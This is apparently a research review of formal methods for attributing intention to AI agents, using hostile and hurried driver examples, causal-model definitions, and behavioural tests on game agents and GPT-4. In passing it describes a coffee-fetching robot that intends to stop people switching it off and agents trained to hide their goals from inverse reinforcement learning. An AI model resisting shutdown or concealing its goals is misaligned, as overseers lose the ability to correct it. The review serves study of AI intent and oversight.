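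This example is deliberately extreme, and the attacker's verdict doesn't seem to be a fluke of this sort. The attacker's average quotient was already above 0.75 after the first batch and varied little between runs. The procedure continued only because the agency was too low. A trace has the same agency whichever driver is under investigation, so waiting for agency to rise does not in itself favour either verdict.

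However, the reported averages imply that mean agency rose from about 0.36 in the first five counterfactual traces to about 0.57 in the next fifteen. With uniform sampling, every batch should have the same expected agency. The cause is unclear, but the method allows investigators to favour traces with high agency. This would produce verdicts sooner, but would base them on scenarios less like the actual crash, where agency was only 0.18.

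The actual crash has little influence on the result. It is one of 21 traces, so it makes up less than 5 percent of a plain average, and less than 2 percent if traces are weighted by agency. The result depends mostly on collisions that never happened, which are reasonable evidence of what kind of driver the attacker is, but weaker evidence that it caused this collision on purpose. In the observed trace, the driver's choices could change the probability of a collision by only 18 percentage points on average, and adding counterfactual traces does not affect that figure.

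Investigators could reduce these problems by deciding in advance how many traces to use and how to choose them. If they need to check the results along the way, they could require stronger evidence at the early checks. They should also report the scores for the observed trace separately.

### Counting only collisions

Counterfactual traces must end in the harm under investigation. (For the distance-based method, the printed formula applies this condition to the observed trace, where it always holds, but this looks like a misprint.) Excluding every trace in which the pedestrian survives might seem to bias the procedure against the driver.

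The bias is smaller than it looks because the quotient depends on what the driver's policy would do from each state, not on how the trace ended. At the crossing, a driver that brakes at every opportunity scores 0 even on a trace that ends in "hit". In the traffic study, the cautious driver's quotient was only 0.14.

More seriously, the condition discards useful evidence. Suppose the pedestrian stands at the kerb and never steps out. An attacker might slow down and wait, while a reckless driver would carry on past. The thesis uses this difference to tell the two apart, but the procedure excludes the trace because it ends safely. It can also exclude evidence in a driver's favour, such as passing up an easy chance to hit someone. Similar states may occur early in traces that do end in a collision, but they may not.

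The procedure also allows traces that the driver would never produce. A trace counts as possible if some action could lead from each state to the next, even if the driver's policy would not choose it. The procedure may therefore score a cautious driver on what it would do at top speed a few metres from a pedestrian, a state it might never enter.

The investigator could instead run the driver's own policy in each varied scenario and keep all the resulting traces, including the safe ones. The driver would have little agency in many of them, so they would add little evidence and the investigator might need more traces. But they would show how the driver behaves when it could cause harm, including when it doesn't.

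### Limits and later work

Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a correct model of everything relevant to the crash, and that such a model is often unavailable. Errors in the model can change the verdict. If sheet ice covered the crossing and braking had no effect, the true scope of agency would be zero. An investigator who used the original braking probabilities would still calculate it as 0.59 before the crash, and find evidence that the non-braker intended the collision. The authors hope that realistic driving simulators and digital twins (detailed virtual copies of physical systems) will make accurate models easier to obtain.

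The method also requires the agent's policy in a form that a model checker can use. If the driver is a neural network, someone must first translate its behaviour into such a policy, at least for the relevant states. The thesis mentions inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour, as a possible aid, but warns that the technique could give wrong results for an agent trained to hide its goals.

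Calculating exact probabilities takes a lot of computation in large models. The paper suggests estimating them from repeated simulations, which takes less computation but is less precise. Policies that remember past events are also harder to analyze, because the computation needed to find the driver's own collision probability grows in proportion to the size of the policy's memory.

The thesis, published two years after the original paper, reports the same experiment with the same numbers. It calls the study a "simple toy example" and leaves tests on reinforcement learning agents in more demanding settings to future work. No independent team appears to have replicated the study since.

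Two other papers apply different measures to related problems. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025) scores how strongly a vehicle is committed to ordinary manoeuvres. In one scene, a car travelling fast with no road signs or vulnerable road users nearby scores 0.993 for keeping to its lane. In another, the analysis identifies actions that would advance a lane change, but the car brakes instead. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* covers situations where more than one agent makes choices, which the 2023 method does not. Its example is a crash between two cars at a snowy junction, but it does not test whether either car intended to crash.

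## How do formal models separate what an agent aims at from its side effects?

The intention quotient depends only on an agent's policy, so it can't distinguish between the hostile and hurried drivers described earlier. The hostile driver wants to hit the pedestrian, while the hurried driver only wants to save time and doesn't care whether it hits anyone. Neither brakes, and both have a quotient of 1.

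No calculation on the policy alone could tell an agent's aims from its side effects. The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. According to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), infinitely many rewards may fit the same policy. For example, a reward that is constant across all states and actions makes every policy optimal. Rawat and Rust's survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same difficulty in economics, where researchers infer people's preferences from their choices.

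Agents that sometimes make mistakes reveal more about their aims. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) considers agents that choose better actions more often, but not always. If the environment is known, their behaviour determines their reward up to a "potential", roughly a bonus for entering a state that the agent gives back on leaving it. At the crossing, an erratic hostile driver would brake by mistake mostly in s3, where braking hardly reduces its chance of a collision. An erratic hurried driver would brake by mistake about equally often in every state, because braking always delays it by the same amount. But an investigator would need to know how the mistakes arise, and hostile and hurried drivers that make no mistakes would still look the same.

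Cano Córdoba accepts this limit, arguing that a systematic fault is "functionally equivalent" to intentional harm from the perspective of other road users. That may be a good reason to take both drivers off the road, but to determine which of them was aiming at the pedestrian, a model has to include what each driver values.

### Intending to influence something

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use causal models, which consist of variables and equations that determine how the variables affect each other. Background variables, whose values come from outside the model, represent chance. The agent chooses an action, has beliefs about how likely various situations are, and assigns a utility to every possible combination of the variables' values.

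Formal models start from the idea that an agent intended an outcome if it would not have acted as it did had its action made no difference to that outcome. The test fixes the relevant variables at the values they would have after the agent's actual action, then compares that action with an alternative. If the alternative is now at least as good, the agent intended to influence those variables, because with them fixed it has no reason to prefer what it did.

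In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. An agent can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. Suppose each death reduces the agent's utility by one. Pulling the lever then has a utility of −1, and doing nothing has a utility of −5.

- If the five were guaranteed to survive, doing nothing would be worth 0, which is better than −1. The agent therefore intended to influence whether they die.
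- If the man on the side track were guaranteed to die, doing nothing would be worth −6. The agent did not intend to influence whether he dies.

In a variant called the loop, the side track rejoins the main track before it reaches the five people, so pulling the lever saves them only because the trolley hits the man and stops. People typically find pulling the lever less acceptable in this case. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner model it with separate variables for whether the trolley hits the man, whether he dies, and whether the trolley stops in time. If the trolley were guaranteed to hit him, doing nothing would also save the five and would be worth −1, the same as pulling the lever. The agent therefore intended the trolley to hit him. But it did not intend to kill him, because if only his death were guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth −6.

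This result depends on the choice of variables. If a single variable represents both hitting and killing the man, the agent intended his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider this model appropriate for someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

Whether an agent intended an outcome also depends on how the definition treats ties. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's shorter conference paper requires the other action to become strictly better, while the full version requires only that it become at least as good. Under the conference definition, the agent in the loop case intended to hit the man only if pulling the lever took some effort, because otherwise the two actions tie at −1.

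Logicians have a related problem with side effects. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, imagine a citizen who pays taxes to avoid legal trouble, knowing that the monarch always spends them on official ceremonies. The taxes are paid if and only if they are spent on ceremonies, but the citizen may intend only the payment. Many logics can't express this because they treat equivalent statements alike, so Khaitovich and Özgün construct one that can. A causal model needs only separate variables for the payment and the ceremonies.

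### Several reasons and several alternatives

The simple test fails when an agent has more than one sufficient reason to act. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are going to have lunch. Each death is worth 50 to him, so planting the bomb is worth 100 if he isn't caught. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, not planting it would be worth only 50, so Louis would still plant it to kill Sibella. Likewise, if Sibella were certain to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. The simple test therefore implies that he intended neither death.

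The full definition allows fixing a larger set of variables that includes the one in question. If both deaths are fixed, not planting the bomb is worth 100, so Louis intended to influence both. The set must also be minimal, meaning no smaller part of it would be enough. Without this requirement, if Louis only wanted to kill Rufus, one could add Sibella's death to the set and call that intended too.

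The result can also depend on the actions one compares. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call these the reference set, which plays a similar role to the comparison set for the intention quotient. In their example, a philanthropist called Daniel values each school and each clinic at 1 and can choose between two programmes, each with overheads of 1:

| | Schools | Clinics | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme 1 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
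| Programme 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Daniel chooses programme 1. If the reference set contains both alternatives, guaranteeing the five schools makes programme 2 worth 9, so the schools alone are enough and he did not intend to support the clinics. If the set contains only doing nothing, neither the schools nor the clinics are enough on their own, so he intended to support both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer the second result. They suggest using the default action as the reference set, sometimes together with what society regards as the moral choice, but acknowledge that people may disagree about the right model.

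### Intending a particular result

An agent can intend to influence an outcome without intending the outcome that actually occurs. For example, a surgeon who removes part of a cancer patient's lung intends to influence whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death if it follows. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add two conditions for intending to bring about a particular value of a variable. The agent must consider that value a possible result of the action, and no other possible value may have a higher expected utility. The patient's death fails the second condition because survival has a higher expected utility for the surgeon.

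They have doubts about this condition when the outcome depends heavily on chance. Someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win the jackpot but hardly intends to, and would also be happy with many of the smaller prizes. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, also considers it extreme to require the best possible outcome, since a good one might be enough.

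Ward and colleagues find two faults in the condition. They imagine an algorithm that recommends videos and earns a reward when the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best outcome for the algorithm but one it can't influence. Since the algorithm does influence whether the user watches in general, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that it intends the user to fall asleep. The algorithm actually chose the video to get the user to watch while awake, but the definition implies that it doesn't intend this, because it is only the second-best outcome.

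### Making another action just as good

Ward and colleagues avoid both faults by applying the test directly to outcomes. By their definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would become just as good as the one it chose once that alternative was guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

For example, suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. The payout is worth 100 to Bob and the garage 40, so burning it down is worth 60 and leaving it alone is worth 0. If the payout were guaranteed, leaving the garage alone would be worth 100, more than burning it down, so Bob intended to get the payout. If the destruction of the car were guaranteed instead, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0, so he did not intend to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire would do so.

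The formal version uses a structural causal influence model, a causal model in which some variables are the agent's decisions and others are its utilities. A "setting" is a combination of values for the background variables, so it fixes everything that is due to chance. Suppose the agent follows a policy π. It intentionally causes an outcome in a setting if there is a reference policy π̂, which it could have followed instead, such that

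expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂ with Y fixed in the settings W.

Y is a set of variables that includes the outcome variable being tested. For each variable in Y, W specifies the settings in which that variable is fixed at the value it would have under π. For the outcome variable being tested, these must include the setting in question. Both Y and W must be minimal.

Y can contain several variables because an agent can have several reasons for an action. Alice donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list. Suppose the donation costs her 15 and each of the three benefits is worth 10, so donating is worth 15. Keeping the money would be worth 10 if she got one of the benefits anyway, and 20 if she got any two. Two benefits are therefore enough to make keeping the money better than donating.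 Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so she intended all three. Y must be minimal because otherwise one could add the mailing list to any of these pairs, and it would count as intended too.

The larger set is needed when the agent would still have sufficient reason to act without one of the benefits, as Louis did with his bomb. Ward and colleagues present Alice's choice as a case where no single benefit would be enough to make her donate, but this doesn't make the larger set necessary. If the donation cost 25, no single benefit would be enough either, yet guaranteeing just one would make keeping the money worth 10, compared with 5 for donating.

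W must be minimal to exclude luck. Ward and colleagues imagine a spy who sends signals to lead enemy submarines into a minefield. When a signal doesn't arrive, the submarine chooses a direction at random. If it chooses the minefield, the spy did not intentionally cause this, because it would have happened whatever the spy did. Fixing the outcome in that setting makes no difference, so a minimal W leaves that setting out.

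The same requirement explains a case that Ward and colleagues take from Ashton. A robot surgeon operates on a patient who has a small chance of surviving with surgery and none without it. In the settings where the operation succeeds, the robot intentionally causes the patient to survive. In the others, the patient dies with or without surgery, so the robot doesn't intentionally cause the death. The robot still wouldn't intentionally cause the death if the operation killed someone who would otherwise have recovered. Guaranteeing that death even without surgery would only make withholding surgery worse, so the death can't be part of the robot's reason for operating.

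### Whose model of the world?

An agent's intentions also depend on what it believes. In an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a man also called Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. The plan makes him so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian.

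To reach this result, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first ask whether the agent intended the action itself. An agent intended an action only if it had an alternative and expected no alternative to be better. Given what Louis believed about the pedestrian, he would have preferred not to run him over.

Ward and colleagues instead use Louis's own causal model, in which the pedestrian and the uncle are different people. In this model, running over the pedestrian has no effect on the uncle, so it can't be a way of killing him. An investigator who used the true model would miss this, because in that model the collision brings about what Louis wanted.

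### Intention requires making a difference

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. "Actual cause" is a technical term from Halpern's work on causation. Suppose Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock, but Billy would have shattered it with his own rock if she hadn't thrown hers. Suzy's throw is still an actual cause because, if we hold fixed the fact that Billy didn't throw, the bottle would have survived without her throw.

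The proof relies on the minimality of W. If the outcome in some setting would have been the same under the reference policy, fixing it there changes nothing, so W doesn't include that setting. In every remaining setting, a different decision would have changed the outcome. An agent therefore can't intentionally cause something that would have happened whatever it did. Khaitovich and Özgün adopt a similar principle, the "control constraint", under which people can intend only what they believe they control. Similarly, the intention quotient is undefined when the scope of agency is zero.

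The proof establishes a stronger result than the theorem, which is that the decision makes a difference even when nothing else is held fixed. Suzy's throw does not make that kind of difference. If she knew for certain that Billy would throw if she didn't, she would not intentionally cause the bottle to shatter under this definition. If all she wants is a broken bottle, throwing and not throwing are equally good from the start, so she has no preference that an intention could explain. Many people would still say that she broke it on purpose. Adding a variable for who broke the bottle would make the definition count it as intentional, but only if Suzy cares about breaking it herself.

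### Means and ends

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues as a means to something else. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot that fetches coffee. It has to get the beans, operate the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off before it has finished. If the outcome of any one step were guaranteed, the robot could skip that step and still deliver the coffee, so it intends all of them.

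*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formalizes instrumental goals using diagrams in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable if its utility would change when that variable alone responded to a different decision. Such an incentive is possible only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to the agent's utility.

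Ward and colleagues prove that the same criterion applies to intention. If there is no such path, the agent can't intentionally cause any value of the variable. If there is one, the agent will do so under some choice of equations and probabilities, but the diagram alone can't establish that it does.

Although the criterion is the same, incentives and intentions can differ. Suppose Bob would give up 5 units of utility to save Alice's car. Burning the garage is now worth 55, but it would be worth 60 if he could spare the car, so he has an instrumental control incentive over what happens to the car. He still doesn't intend to destroy it, because if its destruction were guaranteed, leaving the garage alone would be worth −5 and he would still burn the garage.

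A harder case comes from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's full paper. A student studies for an exam, at a cost of 1, to get good grades, worth 10, which will lead to a job, also worth 10. Studying is therefore worth 19 in total. Not studying would be worth only 10 if the job were guaranteed, but 20 if good grades were guaranteed, because the job would follow. Guaranteeing the grades is enough to make not studying the better choice, and adding the job would make the set larger than necessary, so the student intends to get good grades but not the job.

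Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that the student gets from good grades. Fixing the accomplishment and the job, but not the grades, then makes not studying worth 20. Fixing only one of those two wouldn't be enough, so the student intends both. Ward and colleagues don't discuss the example, but their definition has the same minimality requirement and gives the same counterintuitive result in the original model. An investigator who finds that an agent didn't intend an outcome should therefore check whether the model uses one variable for both a means and something the agent values for its own sake.

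### The two drivers

We can apply Ward and colleagues' definition to the crossing by treating the choice of a whole policy as a single decision made in s1. The background variables determine whether braking would clear the road in each state. Suppose the hostile driver gets 1 unit of utility for a collision and nothing otherwise, while the hurried driver loses 1 each time it brakes. A third, reluctant driver also loses 1 each time it brakes, and loses a further 0.5 if it hits the pedestrian. All three do best by never braking.

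The table compares this with braking at every opportunity, which leads to a collision with probability 0.04 and means braking 1.15 times on average.

| Expected utility | Hostile | Hurried | Reluctant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never braking | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Always braking | 0.04 | −1.15 | −1.17 |
| Always braking, collision guaranteed | 1 | −1.15 | −1.65 |
| Always braking, no delay guaranteed | 0.04 | 0 | −0.02 |

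All three drivers follow the same policy of never braking, but only the hostile driver intended to hit the pedestrian. If the collision were guaranteed even when it braked, braking would be just as good for it as not braking. For the other two, braking becomes just as good only if they are guaranteed to lose no time. Choosing a different reference policy wouldn't change the result for these two, because every alternative to never braking involves braking at least once.

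The diagram alone would have been enough to show that the hurried driver does not aim at the collision, because the collision has no effect on its utility. The reluctant driver's diagram contains a path from the decision through the collision to its utility, so the utility values are needed to show that the collision lowers that utility.

But the hostile driver doesn't intentionally cause every collision. With probability 0.04, braking would fail in all three states, and the pedestrian would be hit whatever the driver did. The driver intentionally causes the collision only in the other settings, which have a total probability of 0.96, equal to the scope of agency in s1. If the late braker's policy were the only reference policy, this total would fall to 0.2, the probability that braking in s3 would have worked. Because the hostile driver never brakes, an investigator may be unable to tell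 which setting a particular crash occurred in.

### Side effects that may still count

The collision was a side effect rather than the hurried driver's aim, and it was foreseen if the driver knew that driving on would cause it. Ashton finds that, under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the man who bombs his own plane for the insurance does not directly intend to kill the passengers. Ashton therefore adds a definition of oblique intent for agents that intend some other outcome. It covers side effects whose probability exceeds a high threshold, either given the action or given that the agent achieves its aim.

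The second alternative matters if the bomb has only a 1.5 percent chance of exploding. The passengers will probably survive, but if the bomber gets the insurance money, they will certainly have died. The bomber therefore obliquely intends their deaths, even though they are unlikely.

On this definition, the hurried and reluctant drivers obliquely intended the collision, since it was certain to happen if they never braked. We can show this without knowing how either driver valued the collision. Ward and colleagues' definition, by contrast, covers only direct intent.

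### What the test requires

The test could distinguish the drivers only because the example specified their utilities. Neither a real car's policy nor the record of a crash reveals them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that agents don't have complete probabilities and utilities, and that constructing them takes considerable computation. They also conjecture that checking their definition is intractable in general, though it is manageable if only a few outcomes matter to the agent.

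Some of the utilities are also hard to interpret. Testing whether the bomber intended to get the insurance money requires knowing how much he would value a payout for a plane that never exploded. Ashton questions whether utilities for such impossible situations make sense. Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version of their definition that is based on how the agent's behaviour changes when an outcome is guaranteed, without using utilities.

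One could also look for intent in the design process. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward and colleagues' definition but counts an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for an algorithm's architecture. This test would cover a driver designed to cause collisions. But it could miss a driver that learned to cause them as a means to something else, and the intention it identifies may belong to the designers rather than the driver.

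Ward and colleagues formalize only a single decision. They argue that this is enough for a Markov decision process, because the agent can choose its whole policy at once and so commit itself to its later actions. At the crossing, a driver's intentions would then be settled in s1. This doesn't fit a driver that sets out to save time and decides only in s2 to hit the pedestrian. An investigator could analyze s2 separately, treating everything the driver does from there on as a new decision, but the definition doesn't cover how the two intentions are related.

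## Can intentions be read from the behaviour of learned agents?

Nobody can directly read the beliefs and utilities of a trained neural network, so Ward and colleagues also define intention using only behaviour. An investigator guarantees an outcome that the agent normally brings about and checks whether the agent then acts differently. In their example, Alice waters her plants but would stop if they were certain to grow anyway, so she waters them with the intention of making them grow.

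### Guaranteeing an outcome

The behavioural definition treats an agent as a "policy oracle", a function that takes a changed version of the environment and returns the policy the agent would follow there. The agent intends an outcome if its policy changes when the investigator fixes that outcome at the value the original policy would have produced. As in the definition based on utilities, the investigator may have to fix several outcomes together, and only in some settings, but must not fix more than necessary.

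Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if the agent meets two conditions. It must be "robustly optimal", meaning it maximizes expected utility in the original environment and every changed one. It must also choose its policy over an alternative only when that policy is strictly better, and switch when the two tie.

The proof works because guaranteeing what a policy already produces doesn't change that policy's expected utility. If an optimal agent switches to an alternative under the guarantee, the alternative must have become at least as good, as the utility-based definition requires. Conversely, an optimal agent will switch if the guarantee makes the alternative better, and the condition on ties ensures that it also switches if the two are equally good.

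Ties turn out to matter for the hostile, hurried and reluctant drivers at the crossing, none of which ever brakes.

- If the investigator guarantees the collision, the hostile driver is equally well off whether or not it brakes. It may start braking, or it may not.
- If the investigator guarantees that braking causes no delay, the hurried driver is equally well off whatever it does, so it may not change either.
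- With the same guarantee, the reluctant driver does better by braking, because it would rather not hit the pedestrian. It will start to brake, which reveals that it had been driving on to save time.

Only the reluctant driver is sure to change its behaviour. The hostile driver is indifferent between braking and driving on, and if it drove on, it would look as if it had never aimed at the pedestrian. A small bonus for braking would break the tie, but the investigator would then be testing a driver with slightly different utilities.

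The definition also assumes that the agent can respond to the guarantee. A finished driving policy will keep choosing the same actions unless the guarantee changes the driver's state. An investigator could instead retrain the driver in the changed environment and compare the two policies. But this would show what the training rewarded, which may differ from what the policy learned to pursue.

### Tests on game agents and GPT-4

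In CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game, the player starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin, which is normally at the right end. Other researchers had trained an agent on such levels and found that it ignored the coin when they moved it. In 2024, Ward and colleagues applied their definition of intention to these results. The agent went on to the end of the level even when the coin was directly in front of it, so they conclude that it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained on levels with coins in many places did change course for the coin, so by the same definition it had intended to get it.

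On ordinary levels, both agents run to the right and reach the coin, so a recording of their play would not show the difference. The test shows it only because the researchers could move the coin. The test also establishes slightly less than the definition requires, because Ward and colleagues did not check every set of outcomes that includes getting the coin, a check they consider infeasible. They show only that getting the coin was not, on its own, a sufficient reason for the first agent to run to the end.

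Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, by adding a sentence to a prompt and checking whether the meaning of the answer changed. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek medical help.

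In another test, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, but stopped if the user had already mentioned a banana. If the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept trying. When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first steered the conversation towards monkeys, then moved on to bananas once the user had said the word. The test therefore also identified getting the user to say "monkey" as a means to an end.

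In the last case, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied naively, the definition wrongly implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user how to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, in which case it did not intend to teach anyone how to make the explosive. Or it may have known all along, but the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In this second case, they think it may have intended to teach the user.

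Both explanations expose the same flaw in the experiment. The added sentence guaranteed an outcome, but it also revealed the subject of the text to GPT-4. A control prompt could name C-4 without suggesting that the user knew how to make it. If GPT-4 refused that request too, the guarantee would not explain its change of behaviour. The heart attack case needs a similar control, because an ambulance on its way also changes which advice is useful.

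The equivalence theorem applies to GPT-4 only approximately, if at all. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 adapts to different prompts well enough to be close to robustly optimal, but acknowledge that it is unclear how far this holds for language models. The theorem also assumes that the investigator's causal model matches the agent's, and this assumption may have failed in the translation case.

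### Intentions without predictions

Model-free agents, which act without predicting the results, have no causal model to match. In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2025) argue that such agents can still have intentions. They compare these agents to people acting on "System 1", a psychological term for fast, intuitive thinking. People do many things intentionally out of habit, without deliberating each time.

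Ashton and Franklin use a definition by the legal theorist R. A. Duff. A person intends a result if they want it, believe that their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. Ashton and Franklin point out that none of this requires planning. An agent's reward can stand in for wanting. If an action tends to produce the rewarded result, training makes the agent more likely to choose it, so arguably the trained policy contains a belief that the action works, and the agent acts because of that belief.

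They acknowledge that this may stretch the notion of belief too far, since an agent without a model doesn't know whether the result is possible from where it is. Suppose someone puts up a barrier between the road and the pedestrian. A person who wanted to hit the pedestrian would see that driving on was now pointless. A model-free driver that had never met a barrier in training might drive on as before, which suggests that it never expected driving on to lead to anything.

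Ashton and Franklin suggest avoiding the problem with another of Duff's tests, under which people intend an effect if they would consider their action a failure without it. Many reinforcement learning agents have a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from each state. An outcome that falls short of this estimate would be a kind of disappointment.

This test can distinguish the hostile driver from the hurried one. The hostile driver's value function would be 1 in every state, so its return would be 1 less than expected if the pedestrian somehow got away. The hurried driver's return would match its expected value of 0 whether or not it hit anyone. However, an investigator needs access to the value function to apply the test, and a deployed policy can run without one.

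The comparison with human habits is weaker. Ashton and Franklin draw on the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who holds that an intentional action depends on a conscious intention the agent has now or formed in the past. Someone who drives to work without thinking once decided to go there, but a network that learned by trial and error never made such a decision. Ashton and Franklin conclude that model-free agents may count as intentional only together with the environment that trained them. To identify an intention, an investigator would then need the policy and either that environment or its data.

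### Intentions from recorded transitions

Investigators often can only watch what an agent does. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) propose a method for this situation in *Policy Graphs and Intention*. They divide what they observe into a manageable number of states, then count how often the agent takes each action in each state and how often each outcome follows. The result is a policy graph, in effect an estimate of both the Markov decision process and the agent's policy.

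A person then suggests what the agent might be trying to do. Each suggestion, or "desire", consists of a set of states and an action to perform in one of them, such as docking at the charger when the battery is low. The agent's intention to fulfil a desire from a given state is the probability, calculated from the graph, that it will do so. The algorithm computes this probability by working backwards from the states where the agent can fulfil the desire, ignoring contributions below a small cut-off.

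The method attributes an intention to the agent only if the probability that the agent will fulfil it reaches a "commitment threshold". A low threshold explains more of the agent's behaviour, but more of the explanations will be wrong. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measure both sides of this trade-off, using the proportion of time that the agent has an attributed intention and the average probability that it will fulfil that intention.

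They tested the method on Overcooked-AI, a game in which two agents make onion soup. The agents put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, scoop it into a dish and deliver it. The researchers used a cramped kitchen and a divided one, where one agent has to pass ingredients to the other over a counter. They built the graphs from 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps and suggested three kinds of desire: putting the first onion in a pot, adding more onions, and serving soup. The pairs of agents differed widely in skill, as their average scores show:

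| Pair | Cramped kitchen | Divided kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents trained together | 387.9 | 395.0 |
| A trained agent and an imitation of a human player | 251.3 | 108.0 |
| A trained agent and one acting at random | 21.6 | 7.6 |

In the cramped kitchen, the graphs showed that one agent mostly cooked and the other mostly served. They also helped to explain hesitant behaviour. In one state, the trained agent was holding a dish in front of a finished pot of soup, but its probability of serving the soup was only 0.505, just above the threshold of 0.5. The imitation of a human player was standing near the dishes, and if it had just picked one up, it would get stuck holding the dish. The trained agent therefore often let the imitation serve the soup.

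In the divided kitchen, the method found no intentions in the agents on one side. These agents could not reach the pots or the serving area, but they could pass onions over the counter, and the soup depended on this. The method could not detect an intention to pass onions because passing onions was not on the list of desires, and it can test only for intentions that someone has thought to include.

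The method also has a more basic problem. Its intention value is the agent's own reachability probability. Unlike the intention quotient, it doesn't take Pmax and Pmin into account. In s3 of the crossing, even a driver that brakes at every opportunity hits the pedestrian with probability 0.8. With "hit" as the desire and a threshold of 0.5, the method would classify this driver as intending the collision, although the driver's intention quotient is 0.

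Montese's ongoing doctoral work, described in *Explaining Agent Intentions* (2026), addresses part of this problem. Montese notes that a high intention value may mean that the agent is pursuing an outcome, that the outcome is easy to achieve, or both. Montese proposes also calculating the "potential intention", which is the highest value the agent could reach if it chose every action with the desire in mind. This is essentially Pmax. Montese plans to use it to work out which of several desires an agent puts first, for example when a car abandons a lane change in order to avoid another vehicle.

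Knowing Pmax doesn't help with the driver in s3. Its probability of 0.8 is still close to the maximum of 1, and only Pmin shows that it could not have done better. But it may be impossible to calculate Pmin from observations of the agent. If a driver never brakes, its behaviour doesn't show what braking would have done. A graph built from that behaviour would contain only one action in each state, so Pmin would equal Pmax and the scope of agency would appear to be zero. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues note that the method can't be used to reason about actions that were never observed, and suggest exploring them if the investigator has access to the environment.

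### How strongly does an agent pursue a goal?

A related group of measures starts from a possible goal and estimates how far the agent's behaviour is directed towards it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases its measure on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. The method finds the most random policy for each level of success an agent could have at the goal, then picks the one that best predicts what the agent does. The score is how much better this policy predicts the agent's actions than random guessing does, measured by the average logarithm of the probability given to those actions.

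Suppose a mouse can go left or right and moves towards a piece of cheese 80 percent of the time. The best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8, and the score is 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. An agent scores zero for any goal it can't influence.

An agent gets the maximum score for a goal if it does either as well or as badly as possible at it. At the crossing, a driver that always brakes makes 1.15 decisions on average, so it scores 1.15 × 0.69, or 0.80, for the goal of causing collisions. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make such scores negative.

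The non-braker, which makes three decisions, scores 2.08 for both causing collisions and saving time, so this measure can't distinguish the two goals either.

In a small simulated world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues found that scores fell as agents acted more randomly. The score for the true goal also fell when they made that goal easier to reach, because more policies would then have succeeded. Scope of agency plays a similar role for the intention quotient. The method can also be used to search for a goal that predicts the behaviour, but the result depends on which variables the goal may refer to. If it may refer to any variable, any agent that always acts the same way in the same state counts as perfectly directed towards performing its own actions.

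Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, aim for a measure that is easier to compute. They call a policy goal-directed if it is close to optimal for many "sparse" reward functions, which give a reward in only a few situations.

Low scores on such measures may reflect a lack of ability instead of a lack of effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with a formula that closely resembles the intention quotient:

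goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance within the agent's abilities − random performance).

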